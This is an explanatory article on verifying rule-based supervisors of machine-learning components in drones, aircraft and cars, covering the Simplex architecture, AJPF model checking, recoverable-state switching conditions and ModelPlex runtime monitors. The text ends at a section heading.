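# Formal verification and runtime self-evaluation of rule-based controllers that monitor machine-learning components

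## How a rule-based controller supervises a learned component

Many machines that drive, fly or inspect without a human operator combine hand-written rules with learned components, which are pieces of software whose behaviour comes from data. For example, engineers build a neural network that recognises pedestrians by adjusting millions of numerical weights until its answers match labelled photographs, without writing down what a pedestrian looks like. A learned component may be right nearly all the time, but a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so engineers often add a controller made of explicit rules to supervise it. The controller monitors the learned component and determines whether to use its output, override that output or stop the component.

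Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. It suits a few hundred readable rules far better than a network with millions of weights. The difficulty is working out how much a proof about the rules establishes about the whole machine, and what other evidence is needed for the rest.

### One cycle of a supervised machine

Suppose a delivery drone is about to land on a marked pad in a garden. Its camera, altimeter and satellite receiver produce new readings ten times a second. A neural network takes the camera image and returns the label "pad clear" with a score of 0.97. Software between the network and the rule-based supervisor checks that the score is above a threshold, such as 0.9, and adds "the pad is clear" to the supervisor's beliefs. A belief here is a statement that the supervisor treats as true, whether or not it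 is. The supervisor's rules use only beliefs as input. One rule might be "if the pad is clear and the wind is below ten metres per second, descend". The motors respond, and the cycle repeats with the next image.

The supervisor's monitor determines from observations whether to raise an alarm. It might compare the network's height estimate from the camera image with the altimeter's reading, and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than two metres. An alarm activates the fallback, which is a simpler controller or a safe action. In this example, the fallback makes the aircraft climb to thirty metres and fly home by satellite positioning, without using the camera.

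If a child is on the pad but the network still returns "clear, 0.97", no alarm sounds, because the altimeter reading is consistent with the image. Every rule fires as intended, and the drone descends based on the false belief that the pad is clear.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, follow the same path from sensor to action in vehicles and drones, and warn that information about uncertainty can be lost at each boundary along it. In the drone, scores of 0.91 and 0.99 both became the same unqualified statement. They want a perception component to pass on the evidence for its label, an uncertainty estimate and the conditions under which the label holds, and to report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The rules can then call for caution when the label is uncertain, but this doesn't protect the child if the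 network's uncertainty estimate is also wrong.

### The rule-based agent and the Simplex architecture

Designers arrange these parts in two usual ways, which differ in what steers the machine from moment to moment.

A rule-based agent can make all the high-level decisions, with learned parts feeding it information. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example of a wheeled rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings among steel drums. The rover is controlled by a belief-desire-intention agent, which selects among prewritten plans according to its beliefs and goals. While the rover is travelling from waypoint A to waypoint B, a sensor reading becomes the belief that an obstacle lies ahead, so the agent abandons B and heads for waypoint C. The learned parts do only narrow jobs such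 as classifying images. The survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a similar division of labour, with learned parts doing perception that would be hard to express in symbols. The rover is a design on paper, but it shows an advantage of rule-based control, because an operator who asks why the robot went to C can be told which belief and rule produced the change.

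In the Simplex architecture, the learned component controls the system directly. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. They built it for a rover and for a Furuta pendulum, a rod balanced upright on the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. The neural networks ran under Linux. The monitor and the safe controller ran in an isolated partition of the same chip, so that a delay or a cyber-attack on the Linux side could not disable them. In their tests, the fallback prevented faults that the learned controller would otherwise have caused.

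Terminology varies. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses the term "high-assurance" controller for what other authors call a backup, and aerospace engineers use "run time assurance" for the wider family of methods that includes Simplex.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove the same of a faster one. They run the fast program inside a verified wrapper that lets it reorder items but not add, delete or alter them. The wrapper then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the fast program exceeds its time limit or fails the check, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination is provably correct with any fast program,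 or even a person sorting by hand, in the wrapper.

A program can check whether a list is sorted in one pass, but there is no comparable check for whether an image contains a child. Sha acknowledges that engineers often cannot tell whether a control command is correct when it is issued. He proposes the easier check of whether the machine would still be in a recoverable state after executing the command, meaning a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. This works well for a pendulum, because a sensor can measure its angle and speed directly. In a car that relies on a learned detector to find obstacles, the switching rule itself uses the detector's output, so the problem of checking what an image contains returns.

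Simplex predates the current wave of machine learning. Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, and according to Nesti and colleagues, its early uses were testing complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while it ran. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, can handle. The untrusted part can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system, in service for less than two years, levelled the wings and pulled up. More recently, *GURU* (2026), a system for automating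 engineering and operations work, has used a rules engine to switch between learned agents and validated solvers.

Production cars do not fit either outline neatly. According to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end AI driving system in parallel with a classical safety stack. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, gave the reason in a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026): "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether the learned system is perfectly safe. A "policy and safety evaluator" hands control to the classical stack when confidence is low. This is recognisably Simplex, except that Huang's switch depends on confidence in the learned system's driving, whereas Sha's depends on whether the vehicle can still recover.

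The robotaxi company Waymo departs further from the textbook design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes the vehicle's path and a separate onboard layer that verifies it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is "AI-based" and compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. NVIDIA also advertises "deterministic, rule-based functions" as guardrails for its robotaxi software and places perception in the same layer. These are the companies' own brief accounts, but they show that a supervisor can include more than rules, so a proof about the rules may cover only part of the supervisor.

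### What a proof covers, and what a running check adds

A proof requires a specification, which is a statement of the required behaviour that is exact enough to be written mathematically. "Whenever the alarm is on, the fallback has control" is exact enough, but "fly safely" is too vague.

Model checking automatically checks whether a property holds in every possible execution of a program or model. Suppose the drone's program runs two rules in order. The first gives control to the fallback when there is an alarm. The second gives control to the learned route planner, which can find the shortest way home, when the battery is low. Three yes-or-no facts (alarm, low battery, fallback in control) make eight possible states, and a model checker examines every state the program can reach. When the alarm and the low battery coincide, the battery rule runs last and gives control to the learned planner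 with the alarm still on. This violates the property, and the tool prints the sequence of events that led to the violation. Testing the alarm and the low battery separately would not have revealed this failure. The drawback of model checking is that each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states.

Deductive proof derives a property by logical steps from the program and the stated assumptions, often with software checking each step. It can cover infinitely many cases at once. Suppose the supervisor caps the altitude *r* that the learned planner requests, so that the command is *c* = min(*r*, 120), in metres. The proof that *c* never exceeds 120 has two cases. If *r* ≤ 120, then *c* = *r*, which is at most 120. If *r* > 120, then *c* = 120. These cases cover every real number *r*, and the proof requires no knowledge of how the planner works.

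The proof covers only the command, though. To conclude that the drone itself stays below 120 metres, one must also assume that the altimeter reads correctly, the motors respond correctly to commands and no updraught lifts the aircraft. Each of these is an environment assumption, a statement about the world or incoming data that a proof relies on. Model checking also depends on such assumptions, through what its model includes or leaves out.

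Runtime verification checks a stated property against the current execution. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, contrasts it with model checking, which checks whether a property φ holds on all executions of a model S (in symbols, S ⊨ φ). A runtime monitor observes only one execution, and only the part that has happened so far, so it needs a third verdict, unknown, besides true and false. For the property "no error ever occurs", the first error makes the verdict permanently false. Until then the verdict stays unknown, unless the monitor has a model of the system that rules out any later error.

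If a faulty run produces the same observations as a healthy one, no monitor can tell them apart. Bollig also constructs a system in which every fault eventually becomes detectable, but with no upper limit on the delay. Such an alarm is of little use two metres above the ground because it may come too late.

All these methods compare a system with a specification, which may itself be wrong. Engineers call this comparison verification, and they call checking whether the specification is right validation. Hobbs and colleagues phrase verification as "Did we build the system right?" and validation as "Did we build the right system?", and NASA's *IV&V Overview* uses almost the same wording. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' examples, two aircraft in formation must never come within 30 metres of each other. A proof could establish that the control software keeps that distance, but pilots and flight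 tests would have to determine whether 30 metres is enough in turbulent air.

*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), a paper on unmanned aircraft, observes that failures often come from incomplete or contradictory requirements rather than coding errors. In these cases, the system behaves correctly until something unforeseen invalidates an assumption about its environment. The paper proposes monitoring those assumptions in flight.

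### Why engineers put rules above learned parts

The first argument for having rules supervise a learned component is that people can read the rules. An inspector can see that the battery rule conflicts with the alarm rule and have it changed. Nobody can read a network's weights that way, so engineers know a learned component mainly through tests, and test results describe only the data in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component meets in use and the data used to train or test it. Nesti and colleagues give the appearance of unseen objects as an example. For the drone, it might be the first snowfall on a pad that the training images showed only in summer, and a high score on the summer images would not guarantee good performance in snow.

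Zheng and colleagues list several tools that can prove properties of neural networks, and a case study that verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. Those results hold for specified sets of inputs. Often the harder problem is stating the property to prove. Safety requirements concern objects and distances, but a camera delivers pixels, and no one has an exact definition of all the images that contain a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues therefore advise concentrating proof on the parts with a checkable definition of correctness, such as the rules and the interfaces.

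Hobbs and colleagues also argue that a safety mechanism reduces verification effort. It has no performance goals to meet, so it is simpler to verify than the controller it guards. The work does not grow when the guarded controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This is especially useful for learned components, which their makers keep retraining; Huang promised successive new versions of the CLA's driving model. But the saving holds only if the mechanism's guarantee does not depend on the learned component's output. If the supervisor takes its beliefs from a perception network, a new version of the network leaves the proof about the rules intact but may change how often the proof's premises are true. Hobbs and colleagues caution that run time assurance does not replace having some confidence in the guarded controller.

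### The kinds of evidence

For the drone over the garden, a proof about the rules can establish whether any combination of beliefs leads to a forbidden command. A proof about the switch can establish whether the fallback always takes over while the drone can still recover. Both proofs depend on assumptions about the environment, so a supervisor may also evaluate itself as it runs, checking its assumptions, abilities and results. These checks provide evidence about the current flight and wind conditions.

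Researchers test an alarm by giving the monitor inputs on which the learned component fails and counting the misses (failures that raise no alarm), then giving it inputs on which the component is right and counting the false alarms. They run similar trials on rule checkers that supervise language-model agents. From a sample of images, they can also estimate how often the classifier reports a clear pad when somebody is standing on it, for images that arise in the same way as the sample. Records from flight tests and public roads cover the complete machine, including mistakes that nobody thought to specify, but rare accidents take a very long time to appear in them, and the software has usually changed by then.

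A proof that the drone never lands on a person has to assume that the classifier never misses a person. Statistics can at most provide an error rate, with a margin, for conditions like those in the sample. Engineers who write an assurance case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) therefore have to work out what the proof implies when its assumption is true only most of the time.

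## Checking every decision the rules can make

A supervisor written as a belief-desire-intention agent bases its decisions on a limited number of beliefs, most of them yes-or-no. Model checking can therefore cover every combination and order of inputs that its program could receive. Researchers at Liverpool and Durham universities built the tools for this in a project called Model Checking Agent Programming Languages (MCAPL). A team from Liverpool and the Daresbury Laboratory then used them to check the program in command of a simulated unmanned aircraft.

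### A supervisor written in Gwendolen

Gwendolen is a programming language for agents of this kind. A Gwendolen program lists the beliefs and goals that the agent starts with, followed by its plans. Each plan has the form

`event : guard <- deeds`

The event is a change, such as a new belief, a new goal or a message. The guard, or context, is a set of conditions on the agent's current beliefs and goals. If the event occurs while the guard is true, the agent carries out the deeds, which may include adding or deleting beliefs, adopting goals, or sending commands to other parts of the machine.

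Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, give several plans from the aircraft's agent, which had 23 of them at that stage. One plan, in simplified form, deals with another aircraft approaching head-on:

`+intruderAlert : B flightPhase(X) <- +store(X), +flightPhase(emergencyAvoid), send(autopilot, avoid)`

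The plus sign marks the addition of a belief, B means "the agent believes", and X stands for the phase of flight the agent believes it is in. If the alert arrives during cruise, the agent stores "cruise", changes its phase to emergency avoidance and informs the autopilot. A second plan restores the stored phase when the alert ends.

*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) outlines the agent's repeating reasoning cycle. In each cycle, the agent adds new beliefs from perception, processes messages, selects an intention and a plan for it, and executes deeds. An intention here is a stack of deeds still to be done, together with the event that prompted them. An agent can have several intentions pending at once, so the programmer can lock a group of deeds together to stop another intention from interrupting them.

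### How AJPF explores every execution

The software that runs Gwendolen programs is written in Java, so engineers can use Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center. Java PathFinder runs Java programs on a modified virtual machine that can return to an earlier point in a run and take a different branch. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends Java PathFinder with checks on an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The MCAPL framework combines AJPF with a toolkit for implementing agent languages such as Gwendolen.

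To use AJPF, engineers write a small Java environment that stands in for the sensors and the rest of the machine. Wherever new information could arrive, this environment makes a random choice, such as whether to send an intruder alert. In an ordinary run, Java picks one option. AJPF instead follows one option to the end of the run, checking the property at every state, and then goes back to the last choice with an untried option. When it reaches a state it has already explored, it abandons that branch. If the property fails, AJPF prints the states that led to the failure. If AJPF runs out of untried options without finding a failure, the property holds for every execution in that environment.

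Many other model checkers need a separate, simplified model of the program, but AJPF checks the code that the agent will later run. As Luckcuck and colleagues point out, it does so before deployment, so the check does not slow the agent down in use. But checking the real code takes longer. Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried both approaches in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). SPIN, a conventional model checker, checked a simple model of the aircraft's controller in milliseconds, while AJPF took minutes or hours to check the Gwendolen agent. However, SPIN's result applies to the real controller only if the model matches it.

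AJPF is still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical work, uses it to check a belief-desire-intention agent that serves as the robot's safety function.

### Writing a property

AJPF's property language combines temporal logic, which describes how the truth of a statement changes over time, with operators that refer to the contents of the agent's program.

| Symbol | Meaning |
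|---|---|
| □*p* | *p* is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇*p* | *p* is true now or at some later moment |
| B *p* | the agent believes *p* |
| G *p* | the agent has the goal *p* |
| I *p* | the agent intends *p* |
| A *p* | the agent does *p* |

With the usual signs for "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒), the main collision-avoidance property of the unmanned aircraft is

□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

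The formula means "it is always the case that, if the agent believes there is an intruder aircraft, then it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency-avoidance phase". Both halves concern beliefs, and the formula sets no deadline, so an agent that began avoiding an hour later would satisfy it. In a later paper with the same title as the 2013 article, *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis acknowledges that AJPF's language cannot express time limits. For a vehicle convoy, her team checked the timing with a second model checker, UPPAAL.

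Properties can also concern motives. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an agent that never intends to take an action it believes will eventually lead to a bad outcome.

### A four-rule supervisor

The delivery drone from the previous section can serve as a small example. On each cycle its classifier returns "clear", "occupied" or, if the image is too blurred, no answer. Its monitor either raises an alarm or stays quiet. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 possible inputs. The supervisor tries four rules in order and applies the first that fits:

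1. If there is an alarm, climb.
2. If the label is "clear", add the belief *padClear* and descend.
3. If the supervisor believes *padClear*, descend.
4. Otherwise, hover.

The third rule stops a single blurred image from interrupting a landing. It makes the action depend on the supervisor's existing assessment as well as the new input, which gives twelve cases.

| Classifier | Monitor | Action without *padClear* | Action with *padClear* |
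|---|---|---|---|
| clear | quiet | descend | descend |
| occupied | quiet | hover | descend |
| no answer | quiet | hover | descend |
| clear | alarm | climb | climb |
| occupied | alarm | climb | climb |
| no answer | alarm | climb | climb |

If each cycle counts as one moment, the property □(B alarm ⇒ A climb) holds because the drone climbs in all six cases with an alarm.

The property □(B occupied ⇒ ¬A descend) fails, and the counterexample takes two cycles. In the first cycle, the label is "clear", so the supervisor adds *padClear* and the drone descends. A child then walks onto the pad. In the second cycle, the classifier correctly returns "occupied", but the supervisor still believes *padClear*, and the third rule keeps the drone descending. A test that began with the child already on the pad would have missed this, because the drone would have hovered.

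An engineer might repair the program by limiting the third rule to cycles with no answer, which makes the property hold. A stricter property is that after "occupied" the drone must not descend until the classifier returns "clear" again. The repaired program violates it on the sequence "clear", "occupied", no answer. The drone descends, hovers, and then descends again because the belief *padClear* is left over from the first cycle. To fix this, the supervisor must delete *padClear* whenever the label is "occupied", even if an alarm sounds in the same cycle. A model checker would find both counterexamples, but only if someone had specified both properties.

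### The unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

The unmanned aircraft had a leftover belief of this kind. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wanted to produce evidence that an aviation regulator could use. Their agent, the Executive, takes a simulated aircraft through eleven phases, from waiting on the ramp at one airport to taxiing to the ramp at another. It makes the high-level decisions, and a flight control system carries them out by adjusting the engine and control surfaces.

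The team wrote 23 properties. Some came from the UK's Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. Others came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot but not written in the rules, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

The collision-avoidance formula above had to represent three written rules. One requires aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, another requires the commander to take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and a third forbids flying dangerously close to other aircraft. But the formula contains nothing about turning right. The team assumed that once the Executive changed phase, the route planner would choose a right turn and the flight control system would fly it. AJPF therefore showed only that the Executive always starts the avoidance procedure. Compliance with the rule also depends on the planner, the flight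 controls and the sensor.

The property required the Executive to eventually delete every belief about the aircraft's fuel level. Otherwise it could hold an old reading alongside a new one and approve a route for which the aircraft had too little fuel. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The trace ended with the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport and the Executive holding a leftover belief that it had 200 litres of fuel. The team found that the Executive received fuel readings at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two. They added the missing deletion and ran AJPF again, and it found no error after 1 hour 58 minutes and 365 states. Flight simulations had not revealed the fault because the simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel.

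This is good evidence for the method, since the error was real and ordinary testing had missed it. Webster and colleagues also planted an error in the 2011 study, when the agent had 44 plans. The rules call for a right turn to avoid a head-on aircraft but left turns near an aerodrome, and the agent was supposed to put avoidance first. The researchers removed that priority, so the aircraft began to turn right and then turned left. AJPF caught the error when they checked the avoidance property.

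They then changed the agent so that it would turn left if the oncoming aircraft showed signs of turning left, as a sensible pilot would. This breaks the written rule, so they replaced the avoidance property with three others, one each for an oncoming aircraft turning left, turning right or giving no sign. The agent satisfied all three. The change was reasonable, but it shows that what it means to verify an aircraft against the Rules of the Air depends on how engineers interpret those rules.

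Rules that contain distances need a more detailed model of the environment. To check that the aircraft never came within 500 feet of another, Webster and colleagues built a simple physical model in which an intruder flew straight towards it. They varied the range of the detection sensor from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held every time. With the sensor at full range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in a flight simulator. They suspected that the difference arose partly because the model let the aircraft change heading instantly. When they gave it a realistic turning rate, the closest approach in the model fell to 929 feet. The aircraft obeyed the rule in both the model and the simulator, but its margin above 500 feet was almost twice as large in the first model as in the simulator.

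A more detailed environment can also make the check less complete. When the alert is simply a yes-or-no value, AJPF tries both. In a physical model, the intruder might never fly into a position that sets off the alert, and then AJPF would never explore the agent's response. The team recommends using several environments with different levels of detail.

### State explosion and the cruise control

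Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the combinations at every step, so the number of possible executions grows very quickly, a problem known as state explosion. With *n* inputs over *k* steps there are 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences. Four inputs give 16 combinations at each step and more than a million sequences over five steps. AJPF avoids much of this work by recognising states it has already explored, but exploring each new state is slow. In the two-hour fuel check, it executed about 1.7 billion Java instructions to explore 365 new states, or roughly twenty seconds per state on the computer the team used in 2012.

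Careful design can reduce the number of states. The Executive polls its subsystems one at a time, partly to limit the orders in which their messages can arrive. Other software can turn measurements into simple beliefs, so that the agent handles only "safe separation" rather than every distance in feet.

Engineers can also assume that some inputs never occur. Dennis demonstrates this with a cruise control that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The property was

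□(B safe ⇒ □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

The property is that once the car has believed that it is safe, from any later moment it will eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. With no restrictions on the inputs, AJPF needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes 17 seconds to prove it. The team then assumed that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10 of the 16 input combinations. With these assumptions, the proof took 1,677 states and 8 minutes 22 seconds, about a third of the states and a quarter of the time.

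But real drivers sometimes press both pedals or accelerate when it is unsafe, and the proof doesn't cover those cases. Dennis's team showed that this gap can hide a real defect. Their original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate dangerously. When they removed that override, the program violated the property under unrestricted inputs, but AJPF still passed it under the two assumptions. They then ran the faulty program in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. A runtime monitor generated from the same written assumptions as the proof detected the violation and issued a warning.

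An assumption that saves time in the proof therefore needs separate justification. Leaving the inputs unrestricted avoids this need, and Fisher and colleagues prefer to explore every combination of incoming perceptions where they can. Even then, the environment contains only the inputs that its designers listed. If the drone's classifier could also return "animal", a proof over "clear", "occupied" and no answer would not cover that output.

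### Correct decisions and true beliefs

With every possible input included, AJPF can prove that the agent makes the right decision given its beliefs. It does not prove that those beliefs are true. Webster and colleagues state openly that they assume accurate sensors. For the aircraft, AJPF established the first of these lines, whereas passengers in the other aircraft care about the second:

- Proved: B intruder ⇒ ◇B avoiding
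- Wanted: intruder ⇒ ◇avoiding

Two further statements would connect the proved line to the wanted property. The first is intruder ⇒ ◇B intruder: whenever there is an intruder, the agent eventually believes there is one. The second is B avoiding ⇒ ◇avoiding: whenever the agent believes it is avoiding, the aircraft eventually does avoid. If all three statements hold at every moment, the wanted property follows. If the detector misses an intruder, the first connecting statement is false and the property no longer follows. The proved line would still be true if the detector never reported anything, because the line's condition would never be met. It would also be true of an agent that constantly swerved to avoid aircraft that were not there.

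Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018), in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods*, acknowledge that representing the environment as yes-or-no facts leaves open whether sensors and actuators work correctly. They call the mismatch between a modelled environment and the real world the "reality gap", and warn that attempts to narrow it often produce models too large to check.

Fisher and colleagues accept this limit but defend the method. They argue that nobody can build an exact model of the real world, so nobody can prove what an action will do there. They also compare the agent to a person, whom others regard as acting safely if the person has considered the available information and made the safest choice they could see. In their example, a robot searches for earthquake survivors. They proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found somebody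 or that the area is empty. If a survivor is buried where its sensors cannot detect them, the robot will leave, but it will have made the best decision it could with the information it had.

To address the problem of false beliefs, Fisher and colleagues propose formal verification for the agent's decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for the continuous control system, and tests in real surroundings for sensors and other hardware. *Verifiable Self-Aware Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis and Fisher, 2020) builds on the same modular design, with the key decisions in one symbolic agent that engineers can inspect and verify. Fisher and colleagues add that certification of ordinary aircraft usually assumes that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, whereas engineers can check whether an agent will try to do so.

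The reply is a convincing defence of checking the rules, because the fuel error was a mistake in the program that better sensors would not have removed. The comparison with a pilot is weaker, because pilots also have to pass eyesight tests before anyone relies on their judgement. The equivalent test for a drone's learned classifier produces error rates, which do not fit into a proof that treats every belief as either held or not held. Probabilistic model checkers can handle such rates, and Fisher and colleagues named uncertainty and probability as the most important next step for their method.

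Combining results from different methods is difficult even when every part has a precise specification. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover with a route planner, a vision system, a heat sensor and two agents. Her team wrote a contract for each module, stating its assumptions and guarantees, and used logic to derive properties of the whole rover from the contracts. One agent's contract guaranteed that, unless the rover needed to recharge, it would head for the location with the strongest heat signal, wherever that was. AJPF could check this only for the locations the team had put into the environment, so the proof covered fewer cases than the contract.

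## Proving that the switch to a fallback comes in time

AJPF can prove that the drone climbs whenever its supervisor believes there is an alarm, but not that the climb begins early enough. A descending aircraft keeps sinking for a moment after its motors speed up, so a proof about timing needs a model of how the aircraft moves. In the Simplex architecture, where the learned component controls the machine directly, most of the safety argument depends on such a proof.

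### Recoverable states and the switching condition

A car one metre from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 m/s is still in a safe state because it has not hit anything, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) calls confusing safe states with recoverable ones a common error in applied run time assurance. A monitor that waits until the machine reaches the edge of the safe states may switch to the fallback too late.

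*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines recoverable states relative to a particular fallback. The recoverable region *R* is the largest set of safe states that the machine never leaves while the fallback controls it. One test system is a simulated insulin pump for type 1 diabetes. Its fallback stops the pump, which is the most any controller can do after an overdose. A patient with normal blood sugar may therefore already be in an unrecoverable state, because insulin the pump has delivered has not yet taken full effect.

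The learned controller may keep control until the next check only if every state the machine could reach by then is recoverable. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Safety follows by induction on the checks. Suppose the machine is in *R* at one check. If the condition holds, the learned controller stays in control, and every state up to the next check is in *R*. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over, and by the definition of *R* it keeps the machine in *R*. Either way, the machine is in *R* at the next check. So a machine that starts in *R* stays there, and since *R* contains no unsafe states, it never reaches one.

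The proof does not depend on how the learned controller works, but it has other premises:

- The model of the machine's motion covers everything the real machine can do.
- The supervisor's estimate of the current state is correct, or wrong by no more than a known amount.
- The delay between checks, including computing time, has a known upper limit.
- The fallback works when the supervisor calls on it.

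### How much room a braking car needs

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, derive the switching condition for a robot approaching a stationary obstacle. The same calculation works for a car. Let *v* be its speed, *b* its braking deceleration, *a* its greatest acceleration and *t* the time between checks. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can from one check to the next. The car then covers *vt* + *at*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *at*. Braking to a stop from that speed takes another (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives

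gap > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*a*/*b* + 1)(*at*²/2 + *tv*)

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second is the price of waiting for the next check.

For *v* = 20 m/s, *b* = 5 m/s², *a* = 2 m/s² and *t* = 0.5 s, the first term is 40 m and the second is 1.4 × 10.25 = 14.35 m, so the gap must exceed 54.35 m. A check based only on the braking distance would let the learned controller continue at a gap of 41 m. Half a second later, the car could be travelling at 21 m/s with 30.75 m left, but it would need 44.1 m to stop. It would hit the obstacle at about 11.6 m/s.

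Changing one premise at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

| Situation | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| As above | 54.35 m |
| The distance sensor may overstate the gap by 3 m | 57.35 m |
| The obstacle may approach at up to 2 m/s | 63.75 m |
| Checks come every second | 69.40 m |
| On a wet road, the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s² | 98.45 m |

If the road is wet but the supervisor still uses 54.35 m, the car could hit the obstacle at almost 15 m/s. The error would be in the value of *b*, not in the formula or how the supervisor applied it.

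The guarantee is also weaker when the obstacle moves. Mitsch and colleagues prove "passive safety", which means that the robot is stationary in any collision. They point out that the robot may still stop somewhere that makes a collision unavoidable. A stronger property, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop, which depends on assumptions about the obstacle's brakes and reaction time.

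### From a proof to a running monitor

The derivation above covers a car on a straight road. Mitsch and colleagues proved the condition for robots driving along curves, using differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine decisions with continuous motion. In simplified notation, the car's program is

((brake ∪ (?enough gap; accelerate)); move for at most *t*)*

The sign ∪ means "either of these", the question mark is a test that must succeed, and the star means "repeat any number of times". The program does not state when the car chooses to accelerate, so a proof about it covers every controller that accelerates only when the test succeeds, including a neural network. If α stands for the program, [α]*P* means that *P* is true after every possible run of α, and ⟨α⟩*P* means that *P* is true after at least one. The theorem has the form

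start → [α](gap > 0)

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that remains true through every repetition. Here the invariant is gap > *v*²/(2*b*), which describes the recoverable region of a car whose fallback is to brake. Braking preserves it because after *s* seconds the gap and the braking distance have both shrunk by *vs* − *bs*²/2. Accelerating preserves it because of the test. Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera. The proofs treat *v*, *a*, *b* and *t* as symbols, so they hold for any values that match the real machine.

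A method called ModelPlex turns such a proof into a monitor. It takes two successive measurements, *x* and *x*⁺, and checks whether some run of the model leads from one to the other, written ⟨α⟩(*x* = *x*⁺). *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the example of a quantity that grows at the rate *x*² + *x*. Measuring 2 and then 3 fits this model, but measuring 2 and then 1 would not, because the quantity can only rise from 2. Before the machine runs, ModelPlex uses proof steps to reduce this check to a formula in ordinary arithmetic. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes the result as a proof done mostly in advance, which measurements complete while the machine runs.

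According to the same overview, an ordinary Simplex monitor checks that control decisions are safe, whereas a ModelPlex monitor also checks that the machine's behaviour fits the whole model. On the wet road, half a second of full braking from 20 m/s should reduce the speed to 17.5 m/s. If the speedometer reads 18.75 m/s, no run of the model connects the two measurements, and the monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is useful, but it comes after half a second of weak braking, and the fallback's guarantee relied on the same brakes.

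*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies these methods to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model for self-driving cars. The proved rules allow the car several choices. The proof also covers a specific controller if every state it can reach is reachable under the rules.

The monitor's code can still contain errors. Suppose a programmer stores *a* and *b* as whole numbers. Many programming languages then round 2/5 down to 0, and the program requires a gap of only 50.25 m. A correct proof of the formula would not reveal this error, because the formula is about real numbers. One remedy is to generate the code from the formula and use a program verifier to prove that the two give the same verdict for every input. This line of work includes *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (2020), whose monitors are written in Rust. Mitsch and colleagues cite an earlier project that used the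 proof assistant Isabelle to verify that a C program implements the specification of a common obstacle-avoidance algorithm. That project relied on a pen-and-paper argument for the algorithm's effect on the robot's motion, and Mitsch and colleagues proved that part formally.

### What each design must establish beforehand

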